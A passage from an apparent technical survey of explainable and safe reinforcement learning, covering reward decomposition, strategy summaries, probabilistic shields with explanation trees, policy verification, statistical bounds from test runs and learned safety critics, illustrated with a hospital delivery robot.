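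The researchers proved that their own rule converges to the correct parts when the agent keeps its estimates in a table. For neural networks, they had only experimental evidence. In the grid world, where they could calculate the right answers, the errors fell nearly to zero.

Reward decomposition is most useful to developers, who can use it to find faults that the total would hide. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues separated the landing bonus, the crash penalty and the fuel costs from the *shaping rewards*, extra points that designers add to guide learning. The agents landed safely, but near the pad their decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards for speed and distance, and hardly at all on the crash penalty. In agents trained with the faulty earlier method, the researchers also found positive estimates for parts of the reward that could only deduct points,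 and traced the error to the software that adjusts the network during training.

Later work has made the method easier to apply. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to actor-critic agents, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. The parts then describe the critic's estimates, which the actor may not follow exactly. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the reward function's code and a description of the system, rewrites the function to return separate parts, and names each part. A developer should check on recorded steps that the parts add up to the original reward. Someone also has to check the names, because users will assume that a part called "safety" covers everything they mean by safety.

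### Predicting rewards and events

Reward decomposition shows what kind of reward an agent expects but not when. Towers gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down 3.52. These values don't show that the drone would start collecting coins early, one at a time, but would get all 4 points from the chest at once, later on.

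Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, changed the network so that it predicts the reward at each of the next N steps. For the drone, the predictions are:

- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

One more entry holds all the predicted reward beyond step N. Each list adds up to the usual estimate, so the agent can choose actions as before. During training, the first entry moves towards the reward the agent receives. Each later entry moves towards the discounted prediction that the network makes one step later for the same moment. The thesis reports that when existing agents for three Atari video games were retrained this way, they came close to their original scores and ran about 10 per cent slower.

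In Space Invaders, a game about shooting aliens, the predicted rewards peaked every eight or nine steps, roughly as often as the agent could shoot. Peaks in the near future were sharp, while later ones spread over several steps. Since each reward in this setup was either 0 or 1, the height of a peak equaled the predicted probability of a hit. This doesn't hold for other rewards, because a predicted reward of 0.5 could mean an even chance of 1 point or a one-in-ten chance of 5.

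Developers can also compare an agent's predictions for two actions. At one moment in a submarine game, the predicted reward came slightly sooner for firing than for doing nothing, and after that the two predictions were the same. A developer could conclude that the choice made little difference, at least according to the agent's estimates.

The method works poorly when rewards are rare. Towers used 40 steps, which is 40 seconds for a hospital robot that acts once a second. If the ward is five minutes away, the reward for the delivery falls into the last entry and the rest of the list is nearly empty. Grouping ten steps into each entry would cover 400 seconds but make the timing less precise.

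Few nurses would want to read 40 numbers, so Towers also had a language model, GPT-4o, summarise them in a sentence. Towers considers these summaries effective, but they need checking. In one example from Breakout, a game about breaking bricks with a ball, the highest prediction was 0.27, or a 27 per cent chance of breaking a brick at that step. GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick "with a high level of confidence", although its instructions explained that the numbers were probabilities.

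Operators may find predicted events easier to use than predicted rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains an action by the outcomes expected to follow it over time. For the hospital robot, these might be the chances of being in the lift after 30 seconds and at the ward after five minutes. Of the works that explain actions by their expected outcomes, Saulières counts 16 that use future states and 10 that use rewards.

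An explanation can also use a recording instead of a prediction. In his thesis, Towers describes a tool that searches past runs for the state most similar to the current one, as measured by the network's internal activity, and plays what happened next. In his first study, 26 student volunteers rated these videos 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that influenced the agent. Videos with written labels for the agent's current skill scored 4.0. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not test whether the students understood the agent.

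Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested users' understanding of agents by asking them to identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 online participants a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals that agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, and was not told which answers were right. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

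| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar past moment | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards, with a written summary | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Participants thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they did little better than guessing when they used the description. They did worse than guessing when they were very confident about the description, although there were only 48 such answers. The students' ratings in the earlier study are therefore weak evidence.

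The 34.9 per cent result for predicted rewards is less impressive than it looks. About half the time, participants recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards, but they were close to chance on the other three goals. The video's advantage is more convincing, but the study had no group that watched the agent play on from the same moment. The benefit may come from seeing any few seconds of the agent's behaviour, rather than from finding a similar past state.

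Recognising a goal helps a developer to debug an agent, but it doesn't show a hospital whether the agent achieves the goal often enough. A recorded video can also mislead an operator about the current situation. The most similar recorded state might show the robot passing a person who was walking away, while the person now in front of it is approaching. The screen should label the clip as a recording and preferably show more than one clip.

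### Summaries of important moments

A new operator can't watch a thousand runs to learn what a robot does well and badly. A *strategy summary* is a selection of short clips that stands in for them. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, selected moments at which the choice of action matters most. They scored the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

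*I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour. The program collects clips while the agent runs. Once the collection is full, a new state replaces the least important one only if it scores higher. The program also keeps the steps around each state, so viewers can see what led to the decision and what followed.

The highest-scoring states often look alike, so a version of the method designed for variety compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection and keeps whichever is more important. Towers faced the same problem when choosing moments for the Ms. Pac-Man study. Selecting for variety as well as importance lowered the average importance by about 14 per cent, but increased the average difference between the selected moments by over 80 per cent. That seems worthwhile for an operator, who learns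 little from ten similar moments.

Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' capabilities better from these summaries than from simpler ones, and better still from the varied version. The method is still a standard baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries with it in a user study. Researchers have also combined it with reward decomposition. Towers describes a 2023 study by Septon and colleagues in which people were asked which of two goals an agent prioritised, or whether it favoured neither. The best accuracy was around 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

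A summary of important moments can mislead viewers about how the agent typically behaves. If six of ten clips show the robot swerving round people, viewers may conclude that it swerves constantly, even if the program found only those six cases in a thousand runs. An operator should see how often each kind of moment occurred, along with a few clips chosen at random.

The score can also be high for easy decisions. At the top of a staircase, driving on might be worth −90 and turning away 8, a gap of 98. At the junction between the main corridor and the service passage, the two routes might be worth 10 and 9, a gap of 1. The summary would then repeatedly show the robot avoiding stairs, which almost any trained robot would do, and leave out the route choice that causes most of its delays.

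For an assessor, the worst omissions come from what the agent hasn't learned. If the robot never encountered a wet floor in training, its estimates for braking and driving on might be almost equal there, so the state would get a low importance score and never be shown. An assessor who wants to see how the robot handles wet floors has to select clips by floor condition.

### Finding where an agent is competent

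The gap between the best and worst action is only one sign that a moment deserves attention. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) searched an agent's history for several kinds of notable moment and made short video clips of them. In their user study, people needed to see a variety of these moments to recognise what an agent could and couldn't do, and when it might need adjustment.

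The later toolkit *IxDRL* (2023) measures seven properties at each step of a run:

- *value*: how much return the agent expects
- *confidence*: how strongly it favours one action
- *goal conduciveness*: whether its prospects are improving
- *incongruity*: how far the outcome differs from what it expected
- *riskiness*: how much worse a wrong action would be than the right one
- *stochasticity*: how much chance affects the outcome
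- *familiarity*: how well the agent knows this kind of situation

Riskiness here is a difference in expected return, not the probability of breaking a safety requirement. A robot at the top of the stairs might have a high riskiness score but almost no chance of falling.

In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) used such measurements to find the conditions that affect an agent's competence. Their program groups runs with similar measurements, using no other information about the runs. A developer can then look for what the runs in a group have in common. For the hospital robot, one group might contain runs in which confidence and expected return both drop halfway through, and most of those might pass through the lift lobby during visiting hours. The developer would know where to train the robot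 further, and the hospital might keep it out of the lobby at those times.

The researchers used SHAP values to find out which parts of the situation produce these measurements. SHAP divides a number among the inputs that contributed to it. In the lobby, it might attribute most of the drop in confidence to the number of people nearby and little to the battery. That would suggest varying the number of people in the next test, though it wouldn't prove that the crowd causes the failures.

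Most of these measurements come from the agent's own estimates, so an agent that is confidently wrong can look competent. The groups are best used to choose test conditions, and each group needs a success rate counted from actual runs.

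## Explaining a single agent's safety from a model of its environment

A few hundred test runs are enough to estimate how often the hospital robot delivers on time. They are nearly useless for checking a collision limit of 1 in 365,000 runs, because a robot that collides at a hundred times the allowed rate still has about a 95 per cent chance of completing 200 runs without a collision. If engineers have a model of the hospital, in the form of a Markov decision process, a program can calculate the risk from it. The results can also show which actions to block while the robot runs, and why.

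### How a shield works

At each step, a *shield* allows the actions whose risk is at or below a threshold and blocks the others. Some shields give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. Others check the agent's choice and, if it is blocked, replace it with an allowed action. Either way, the neural network still drives the robot but can't carry out a blocked action.

The earliest shields for reinforcement learning blocked every action that might lead to a breach of the safety requirement, however unlikely the breach was. Such a shield would keep a hospital robot at its charger, since somebody could always step out of a doorway. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used model checking to calculate the probability of a breach, so that a shield could allow small risks. The basic shield covers one agent and uses a known model, while others use a learned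 estimate of risk or cover several agents.

The *risk of a state* s over the next h steps is the lowest probability of a breach that any policy could achieve from there:

risk(s, h) = min_π Pr_π(breach within h steps | s).

The *risk of an action* a is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1).

The program calculates these numbers backwards. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in a state that breaches the requirement and 0 in every other state. The program uses these values to work out the risk of each action with one step left, and gives each state the risk of its safest action. It then does the same for two steps and so on up to h.

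For example, the robot is at a corner and can drive on or wait. If it drives on, there is a 90 per cent chance that the corridor is clear, which is a state with a risk of 0.02, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody is there, which is a state with a risk of 0.6. The risk of driving on is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078.

With a threshold of 0.075, the shield blocks it. (A real hospital would need a far lower threshold.)

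Because the first formula takes a minimum, these risks assume that the robot will act as safely as possible from the next step on. The trained policy may not do that, so the robot's actual chance of a collision may be higher than the state's risk.

### Four kinds of state

A shield is usually a table listing the allowed actions for every state, and people find a table with thousands of rows almost as hard to understand as a neural network. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the table into short explanations. They start by sorting the states into four categories:

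- *safe*: every action has a risk at or below the threshold
- *critical*: some actions are at or below the threshold and others are above it
- *dangerous*: the agent has not breached the requirement, but every action is above the threshold
- *unsafe*: the agent has already breached the requirement

The shield allows every action in a safe state and only the low-risk actions in a critical one. In a dangerous state it allows only the action with the lowest risk, although engineers could choose a fixed emergency action instead, such as braking. In an unsafe state it allows no actions.

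An allowed action can therefore be very risky. If a bed is rolling towards the robot in a narrow passage, reversing might carry a 40 per cent risk of a collision, and every other action a higher risk. The shield would allow reversing, but a screen that showed only "Allowed: reverse" would mislead the nurse into thinking it was safe. The screen should also show that the state is dangerous.

### Three trees for three questions

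Rieder and colleagues illustrate their explanations with a car at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7, four metres ahead. The shield has blocked the car from keeping the same speed, and a human operator wants to know why.

A *state tree* shows how serious the situation is. In this case, the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. An *action tree* shows what the car may do. It may only brake because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away; at a greater distance, it could also keep its speed. A *consequence tree* shows what would happen if the car did something else. If it kept its speed, it would be at position 5 after one step, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two more steps even if it braked.

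The program builds the state tree before the agent starts work. It labels every state in the model with its category, then looks for yes-or-no tests that separate the categories. A test can compare a basic feature with a number, such as "speed is at most 20", or use a predicate supplied by people, such as one based on the distance to the nearest hazard. The program keeps splitting until each leaf (end point) of the tree contains only one category, so the finished tree classifies every state in the model correctly. Rules fitted to recorded runs are not guaranteed to do this, because they depend on which states were recorded.

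The action tree covers only the states that share a leaf of the state tree with the current state, so it can be much smaller than a tree for the whole shield. Each of its leaves holds a set of allowed actions. In a dangerous state, the action tree shows which action is least risky and which features of the situation determine that.

To build the consequence tree, the program assumes that the agent takes the blocked action now and the safest available action at every later step. It finds the most probable path to a breach, then the next most probable, and stops when their combined probability reaches the threshold. Paths that begin the same way share a branch. In one of the paper's examples, the path probabilities add up to 0.08 against a threshold of 0.075, which is enough to justify blocking the action. The true risk could be well above 0.08 because the program stops before finding every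 path, so a user who asks how risky the action is should get the number that the shield calculated.

### Tests on ice, roads and runways

Rieder and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it, and each move has a 5 per cent chance of sending it in a different direction. The researchers set the threshold at 0.075, did not limit the number of steps, and supplied predicates for the distance to the nearest hole, overall and in each compass direction.

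They generated ten random grids for each of ten sizes, from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50. Calculating the shield took 15.4 seconds on average for the largest grids, and learning a tree took about 2 seconds at any size. With holes in about 15 per cent of the cells, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield's table. With holes in 4 per cent, the trees stayed small even on very large grids. With holes in 20 per cent, they grew, because cells surrounded by several holes made critical and dangerous states harder to tell apart. A crowded ward might cause the same difficulty.

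The shield also helped the agent learn. Over five training runs, agents with a shield learned to reach the goal, while agents without one stayed in the safe area near the start and failed to learn the task.

In the highway environment, a car must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The four versions have two or three lanes and a fixed or variable speed. In the taxiing environment, an aircraft must stay close to the centreline and within 20 degrees of the right heading. On slippery ground, steering has a 10 per cent chance of turning the aircraft 5 degrees too far. The threshold is 0 in both environments.

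| Environment | Shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | State tree | Action tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

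The table gives the number of entries in each shield and the number of nodes in each tree, counting tests and leaves. The reduction is most impressive in the largest case, where 232,216 entries become a state tree of 57 nodes and action trees of about 45. The paper's appendix gives slightly under 70 and 36 for the same case, so these sizes are approximate. Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all, since a single tree for the whole shield has only 555 nodes.

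Splitting the explanation into two levels helps much less in the simpler cases. With three lanes and a fixed speed, the state tree has 17 nodes and the single tree has 18. With two lanes and a fixed speed, both have 7, so the single tree is more useful because it also gives the allowed actions.

Some trees are also much larger than average. With two lanes and a variable speed, the average of 33 nodes comes from one action tree with 81 nodes and several small ones. A driver whose car is in a state covered by the large tree gets a much more complicated explanation. But the number of nodes is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a user has to follow just one path through each tree. The researchers did not test whether people understood the trees, and they list a user study as future work.

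### What the guarantee leaves out

The shield's guarantee applies to the model, so any error in the model weakens the guarantee. With three lanes and a variable speed, the shielded car had a few crashes during training even though the threshold was 0. Rieder and colleagues attribute these crashes to inaccuracies in their model. The explanations would have had the same inaccuracies, since they come from the same model.

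Small errors can also change which actions the shield blocks. At the hospital corner, a 10 per cent chance of meeting somebody gave a risk of 0.078, and the shield blocked the robot from driving on. If the true chance is 9 per cent, the risk is about 0.072 and the shield should have let the robot continue. An explanation should show when a decision is this close to the threshold, especially if the probabilities come from a few weeks of observations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes learning the model from data. This helps when nobody knows the probabilities in advance, but the shield then depends on the quality of the data.

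The requirement can be wrong too. The paper's main text limits the aircraft's distance from the centreline to 0.8 metres, but its appendix gives the limit as 80 decimetres (8 metres). One test in the taxiing tree checks whether the aircraft is within 40 decimetres of the limit, so the model evidently used 8 metres. An assessor who read the tree could catch this kind of mistake. But a tree can't reveal a hazard that the requirement omits, such as the trolley hitting somebody's heels when "contact" covers only the front bumper.

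Sometimes no shield can meet the requirement, for example because people can step out closer to the robot than its stopping distance. The hospital would then have to change the requirement, the robot or the building. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) covers how to explain such cases.

Even with a perfect model, small allowed risks can add up over a run, just as they do under a per-step collision limit. Suppose a robot takes ten shortcuts that each carry a 5 per cent risk of a collision and no risk afterwards. The shield allows every shortcut because each risk is below the threshold of 7.5 per cent, but over all ten the robot has about a 40 per cent chance of hitting somebody.

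*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in experiments. In one power-management task, the probability of reaching a bad state was supposed to be at most 1 per cent. A shield that judged each action separately allowed everything the agent tried, and the probability was 47.9 per cent. A shield that took the agent's earlier choices into account kept the probability to 1 per cent and still allowed 79 per cent of the agent's choices.

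A shield that keeps track of earlier choices can interfere with an agent that is already safe. When the limit is zero, a shield can guarantee safety without such interference, but Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can always do both when the limit is above zero. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability, each floor has one action that always causes a collision, and the overall limit is 50 per cent. A robot that would take the bad action on only one floor meets the limit, but a robot that would take it on both floors does not. The robot reaches only one floor in each run, so the shield has no information about what it would do on the other. If the shield blocks the bad action on either floor, it interferes with some robots that meet the limit, but if it allows the action on both floors, it fails to stop a robot that exceeds the limit.

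This also makes explanations harder. The shield may allow an action on one run and block the same action in the same state on another, because the robot took more risks earlier in the second run. A tree that uses only the current state can't explain the difference. Once a policy is trained, engineers can avoid part of the problem by calculating its collision probability with the shield in place and comparing that with the requirement.

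The model must also have a limited number of separate states, so engineers have to round positions and speeds. With 2,000 possible positions for the robot, eight headings, four speeds and 2,000 positions for one person, a hospital model has 128 million states. Adding a second person raises the total to 256 billion. Engineers can reduce the number by modelling only what matters for safety, such as the nearest person and the stopping distance, but they have to justify leaving out everything else.

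People also have to supply good predicates. The trees for three lanes and a variable speed were large partly because of special cases in which the car could move into the rightmost lane and then brake in time or switch back. Rieder and colleagues expect that a predicate for these cases would shrink the state tree drastically, but someone would have to know the subject well to think of it.

Finally, the trees explain the shield, not the learned policy. They can show a nurse why the robot may not drive through a doorway, but if the robot may either wait or reverse, they don't show why it waits. They fully explain the robot's action only when the shield allows no other. Explaining a choice among allowed actions requires reward decomposition or another method for explaining performance.

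### Policies small enough to verify

Engineers can try to verify the network itself instead of adding a shield to it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks on one decision from checks on a whole run. A check on one decision might prove that the robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly wrong. These checks are the most mature, but a series of acceptable decisions can still end in a collision. Checks on whole runs need a model of the environment and soon require too much computation. According to the survey, shields too have mostly worked in small environments with discrete states.

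Engineers can also replace the network with a decision tree. They run the trained network, record its actions in many states, fit a tree to the records, and let the tree control the agent. However, the tree may perform worse than the network. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared ten networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. In pole balancing, the tree earned 488 points and the network 500. For a simulated two-legged walker, the tree earned 1,815 and the network 3,917. The tree is an attractive replacement for pole balancing, but for the walker, a shield would let engineers keep the better policy.

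Ringer and Tokic also pruned the trees to make them easier to read. They measured readability by the number of leaves and did not test it on people. In a simulated moon landing, a tree with 32 leaves still earned 78 per cent of the network's return. Their most successful method removes the branches that the agent uses least, as long as the return stays above a limit. Like other methods that favour common situations, it could discard the branch for a person stepping out of a doorway, so anyone who uses it should recheck the safety requirement after pruning.

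A tree is easier to verify than a network because each leaf gives one action for a bounded region of states. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to follow whole regions of states through time. It starts with all possible starting states. At each step, it divides the states according to the tree's tests, moves each part forward under its action, and checks whether any part has left the safe region. The calculated regions are slightly too large, so a "safe" result is a proof, but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

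A policy with a high return may still be unsafe. The researchers tried to verify six tree policies for pole balancing, three of them extracted from networks. All six had nearly the maximum return, but the program could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. The researchers found actual failures in two of them. In one, the failures came from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss them.

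König and colleagues then retrained the trees on the states that had led to failures. For pole balancing, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423, and most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The method worked better for the car that rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a policy that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, compared with 46 runs without the failure states. Both tasks are simple and have known, deterministic dynamics, unlike a hospital corridor.

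A tree that a program can verify may still be too large for people to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees with about 1,800 tests for each agent.

If engineers have a complete model, they may not need to train a network. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates the best policy from the model and then looks for a small decision tree whose result is at most ε worse. In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without sliding into obstacles. An exact tree made with an earlier tool has 33 nodes. Accepting a success probability up to 0.001 lower reduces the tree to five nodes, which send the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. The tool also takes predicates from the model's description, so people don't have to invent them.

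With ε at 0.01, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 test problems. That ε is far too high for the hospital, since it is 3,650 times the permitted collision risk of 1 in 365,000. With ε at one in a million, about a third of the permitted risk, 28 of the 38 trees were still that small. But most of these problems had between 40,000 and 500,000 states, so the hospital would first need a much smaller model of its corridors than one with 128 million states.

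## Explaining a single agent's safety from test runs and learned risk estimates

Engineers often lack a model of the environment that is good enough to calculate risks from. The hospital may not know how often people step out of doorways, or its corridors may hold too many people for a program to check every state. Engineers then have to rely on runs of the robot. They can count collisions to put an upper bound on the overall collision rate, and they can train a second network on the recordings to estimate which situations are dangerous.

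### What clean runs support

Suppose the robot completes 500 test runs without touching anybody. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a robot completes 500 runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, because a robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 operations.

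To support a limit of 1 collision in 365,000 runs, the hospital needs about 1.1 million clean runs, or three years of work for its fifty robots. A single collision raises the number to about 1.7 million. Even a robot with half the permitted collision rate has a 78 per cent chance of at least one collision in the first 1.1 million runs, and so of failing the test. A robot that fails this way may be safe enough, but the runs haven't shown it. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), which tests agents that recommend plans for air missions, treats this kind of failure as inconclusive.

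When the runs include some violations, the *Clopper–Pearson* method gives the corresponding bound. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test agents whose suppliers keep the network secret, so the tester can only send in observations and receive actions. A run fails if the agent doesn't complete its task or if its total cost exceeds a limit. Counting both kinds of failure prevents an agent from passing by ending its runs before anything can go wrong. In one task, a simulated car failed 4.6 per cent of 10,000 runs, below the permitted 5 per cent, but it did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1 per cent.

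The bound assumes that the runs are independent and share one violation rate. If a supplier trains five networks and each completes 100 clean runs, the hospital can count only 100 runs for the network it installs, which gives a bound of 3 per cent. For the same reason, the air mission study calculates no bound from runs that mix training seeds or scenarios. An engineer also can't restart the count after every collision and stop at the first 500 clean runs in a row, since almost any robot would pass eventually.

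A bound also applies only to the tested conditions. GS and colleagues tested an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. It passed under normal conditions, failing 2.9 per cent of runs. When they added random errors to both its sensors and its actions, it failed 68 per cent. With errors in the actions alone, the failure rate stayed at about 3 per cent, so a test without sensor errors would have missed the problem. Likewise, the hospital can't use five hundred failure-free runs on dry floors to bound the failure rate on wet ones.

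### Learning to estimate risk

Explaining to a nurse why the robot stopped at a particular door requires a risk estimate for each state and action, which an overall bound doesn't provide. Without a model, engineers can train a network called a *safety critic* or *risk critic* to predict future cost from recorded steps.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give the standard learning target. After each step, training moves the estimate Q_risk(s, a) towards

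c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × Q_risk(s′, a′).

Here c is 1 if the state breaches the safety requirement and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. A breach ends the run, so the factor 1 − c excludes anything after it. The discount γ_risk gives more distant breaches less weight.

This estimate describes what happens if the agent keeps following its own policy. That is closer to what an operator wants to know than the exact risk a shield calculates from a model, which assumes the safest possible behaviour after the next step. But the discount makes the estimate easy to misread. In one of the simulated navigation tasks in *Recovery RL*, γ_risk is 0.65 and the agent treats an action as dangerous if its estimate is above 0.2. A certain crash five steps away has an estimate of 0.65⁵, or about 0.12, which is below that threshold. The estimate doesn't exceed 0.2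 until the crash is three steps away.

The estimate equals a probability only if γ_risk is 1, so a screen that displayed the 0.12 in the example above as "12 per cent risk of collision" would be badly wrong. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a higher γ_risk gave earlier warning, but too high a value spread the risk over so many states that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart.

Collisions are also rare in recordings of a good robot, so the critic has few to learn from. For the same navigation task, the researchers deliberately steered the agent into obstacles, and 778 of the 8,000 steps they used for initial training contained a breach. A hospital would have to do this in a simulator or with dummies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps unsafe steps in a separate store and continues to train on them,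 so the critic doesn't forget them as the agent improves. Its critic gives a deliberately cautious estimate of the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps, which is easier to explain than a discounted sum.

### Checking the estimates against outcomes

*EigenSafe* (2025) points out that many learned safety scores don't correspond to the probability of staying safe. These scores may still rank situations correctly, which is enough for choosing where to test. Before reading a score as a probability, engineers need to check its *calibration*. If the score is well calibrated, about 10 per cent of the moments with an estimated risk of 10 per cent should lead to a breach.

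Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained networks to predict from camera images whether a system would be safe some steps later. The raw probabilities were often inaccurate. For pole balancing, one network's predictions 30 steps ahead differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 74 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted its outputs to fit the outcomes of runs not used in training, the difference fell to 0.6 points. For a small physical car, 90 frames ahead, the same correction reduced the error from 28 points to 7.

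A well-calibrated prediction can still be uninformative. A network that always predicts the average risk is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. In a simulated car race, one of the networks classified 27 per cent of the unsafe cases as safe when it predicted 60 frames ahead, and 54 per cent at 180 frames. Errors also increased when conditions changed. A network that judged whether an image showed a safe situation missed 0.4 per cent of unsafe images from normal conditions, but 53 per cent of those that looked very different from its training data. Adapting the network to the new images, without labelling them, reduced the 53 per cent to 7 per cent.

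Mao and colleagues also calculated margins of error for their corrected probabilities, and these margins averaged between 4 and 9 percentage points. That may be good enough for deciding when a robot should slow down, but it is far too wide for verifying a limit of 1 in 365,000. A better network would not solve this, because checking such a small probability takes as many runs as testing the robot directly.

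### Adding risk to a policy graph

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) make risk estimates readable by attaching them to a policy graph made with CAPS, which clusters recorded states and labels the groups with the user's predicates. They train two critics, one for future reward and one for future cost, and average each critic's estimates over the states in a group. A reader of the hospital robot's graph might see that "person near, moving" has a high expected reward and a risk estimate of 0.3, and that the group that most often follows it has a risk estimate of 0.05. The critics need only recordings, so a developer can add them to any finished policy.

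The paper's loss formula omits the immediate cost c and the discount. It compares each estimate only with the next one, so a network that gave every state the same number would fit it perfectly. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the target as discounted future cost. An implementation should use the standard target, which includes both.

A group's average can hide a few very risky states, just as the robot's average collision risk hid the lift lobby. An assessor should also see the highest estimate in each group and the number of states above the threshold.

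If the agent has a separate policy for avoiding danger, the graph also labels each action as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", according to which policy chose it. An operator can see from the label that behaviour changed because the estimated risk was too high and the safety policy took over, but not why that policy turned left instead of braking. Each label is set by the majority of decisions in a group, so a group in which the safety policy made 51 of 100 decisions gets the same label as one in which it made all of them.

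### Finding and repairing weak states

Developers can use the graph to decide where to test. Shefin and colleagues build one from 500 runs and pick out the states where the policy chooses an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. They then run the agent another 500 times, replacing some of its actions in those states with harmful ones, and build a second graph to see where the mistakes lead. At a replacement rate of 50 per cent, the agent's safety score, based on how much of an episode it spends acting safely, fell by about 72 per cent. The test measures how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, but not how often the agent would make one by itself.

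To repair the agent, the developers keep its network unchanged and add a safety policy trained only to avoid cost. Whenever the estimated risk of the agent's chosen action is above a threshold, the safety policy chooses the action instead. A third graph then shows whether the repair worked and whether new weak states have appeared.

The researchers compared three protected agents. Two had separate safety policies, one from the AdvExRL method and one from *Recovery RL* (labelled RRL-MF). The third, SQRL, was trained for the task and safety together. All three withstood the harmful actions better than the plain agent, and the AdvExRL agent was affected least.

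This procedure uses the same risk estimate to choose which states to test and to decide when the safety policy takes over. If the critic underestimates a hazard that was missing from its recordings, such as a wet floor, both the tests and the safety policy will miss it. Developers should therefore also test randomly chosen states and states taken from accident reports.

A correct alarm may also come too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether their recovery policy was already in control when each violation occurred. In a simulated task of lifting one block without toppling others, it was in control for over 95 per cent of violations. On a physical surgical robot, it was not in control for any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger. The researchers suggest that an agent with a weak recovery policy could call a human supervisor. That would help only if the warning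 came early enough. For example, a hospital robot that acts once a second and warns three steps ahead would give a nurse three seconds to respond.

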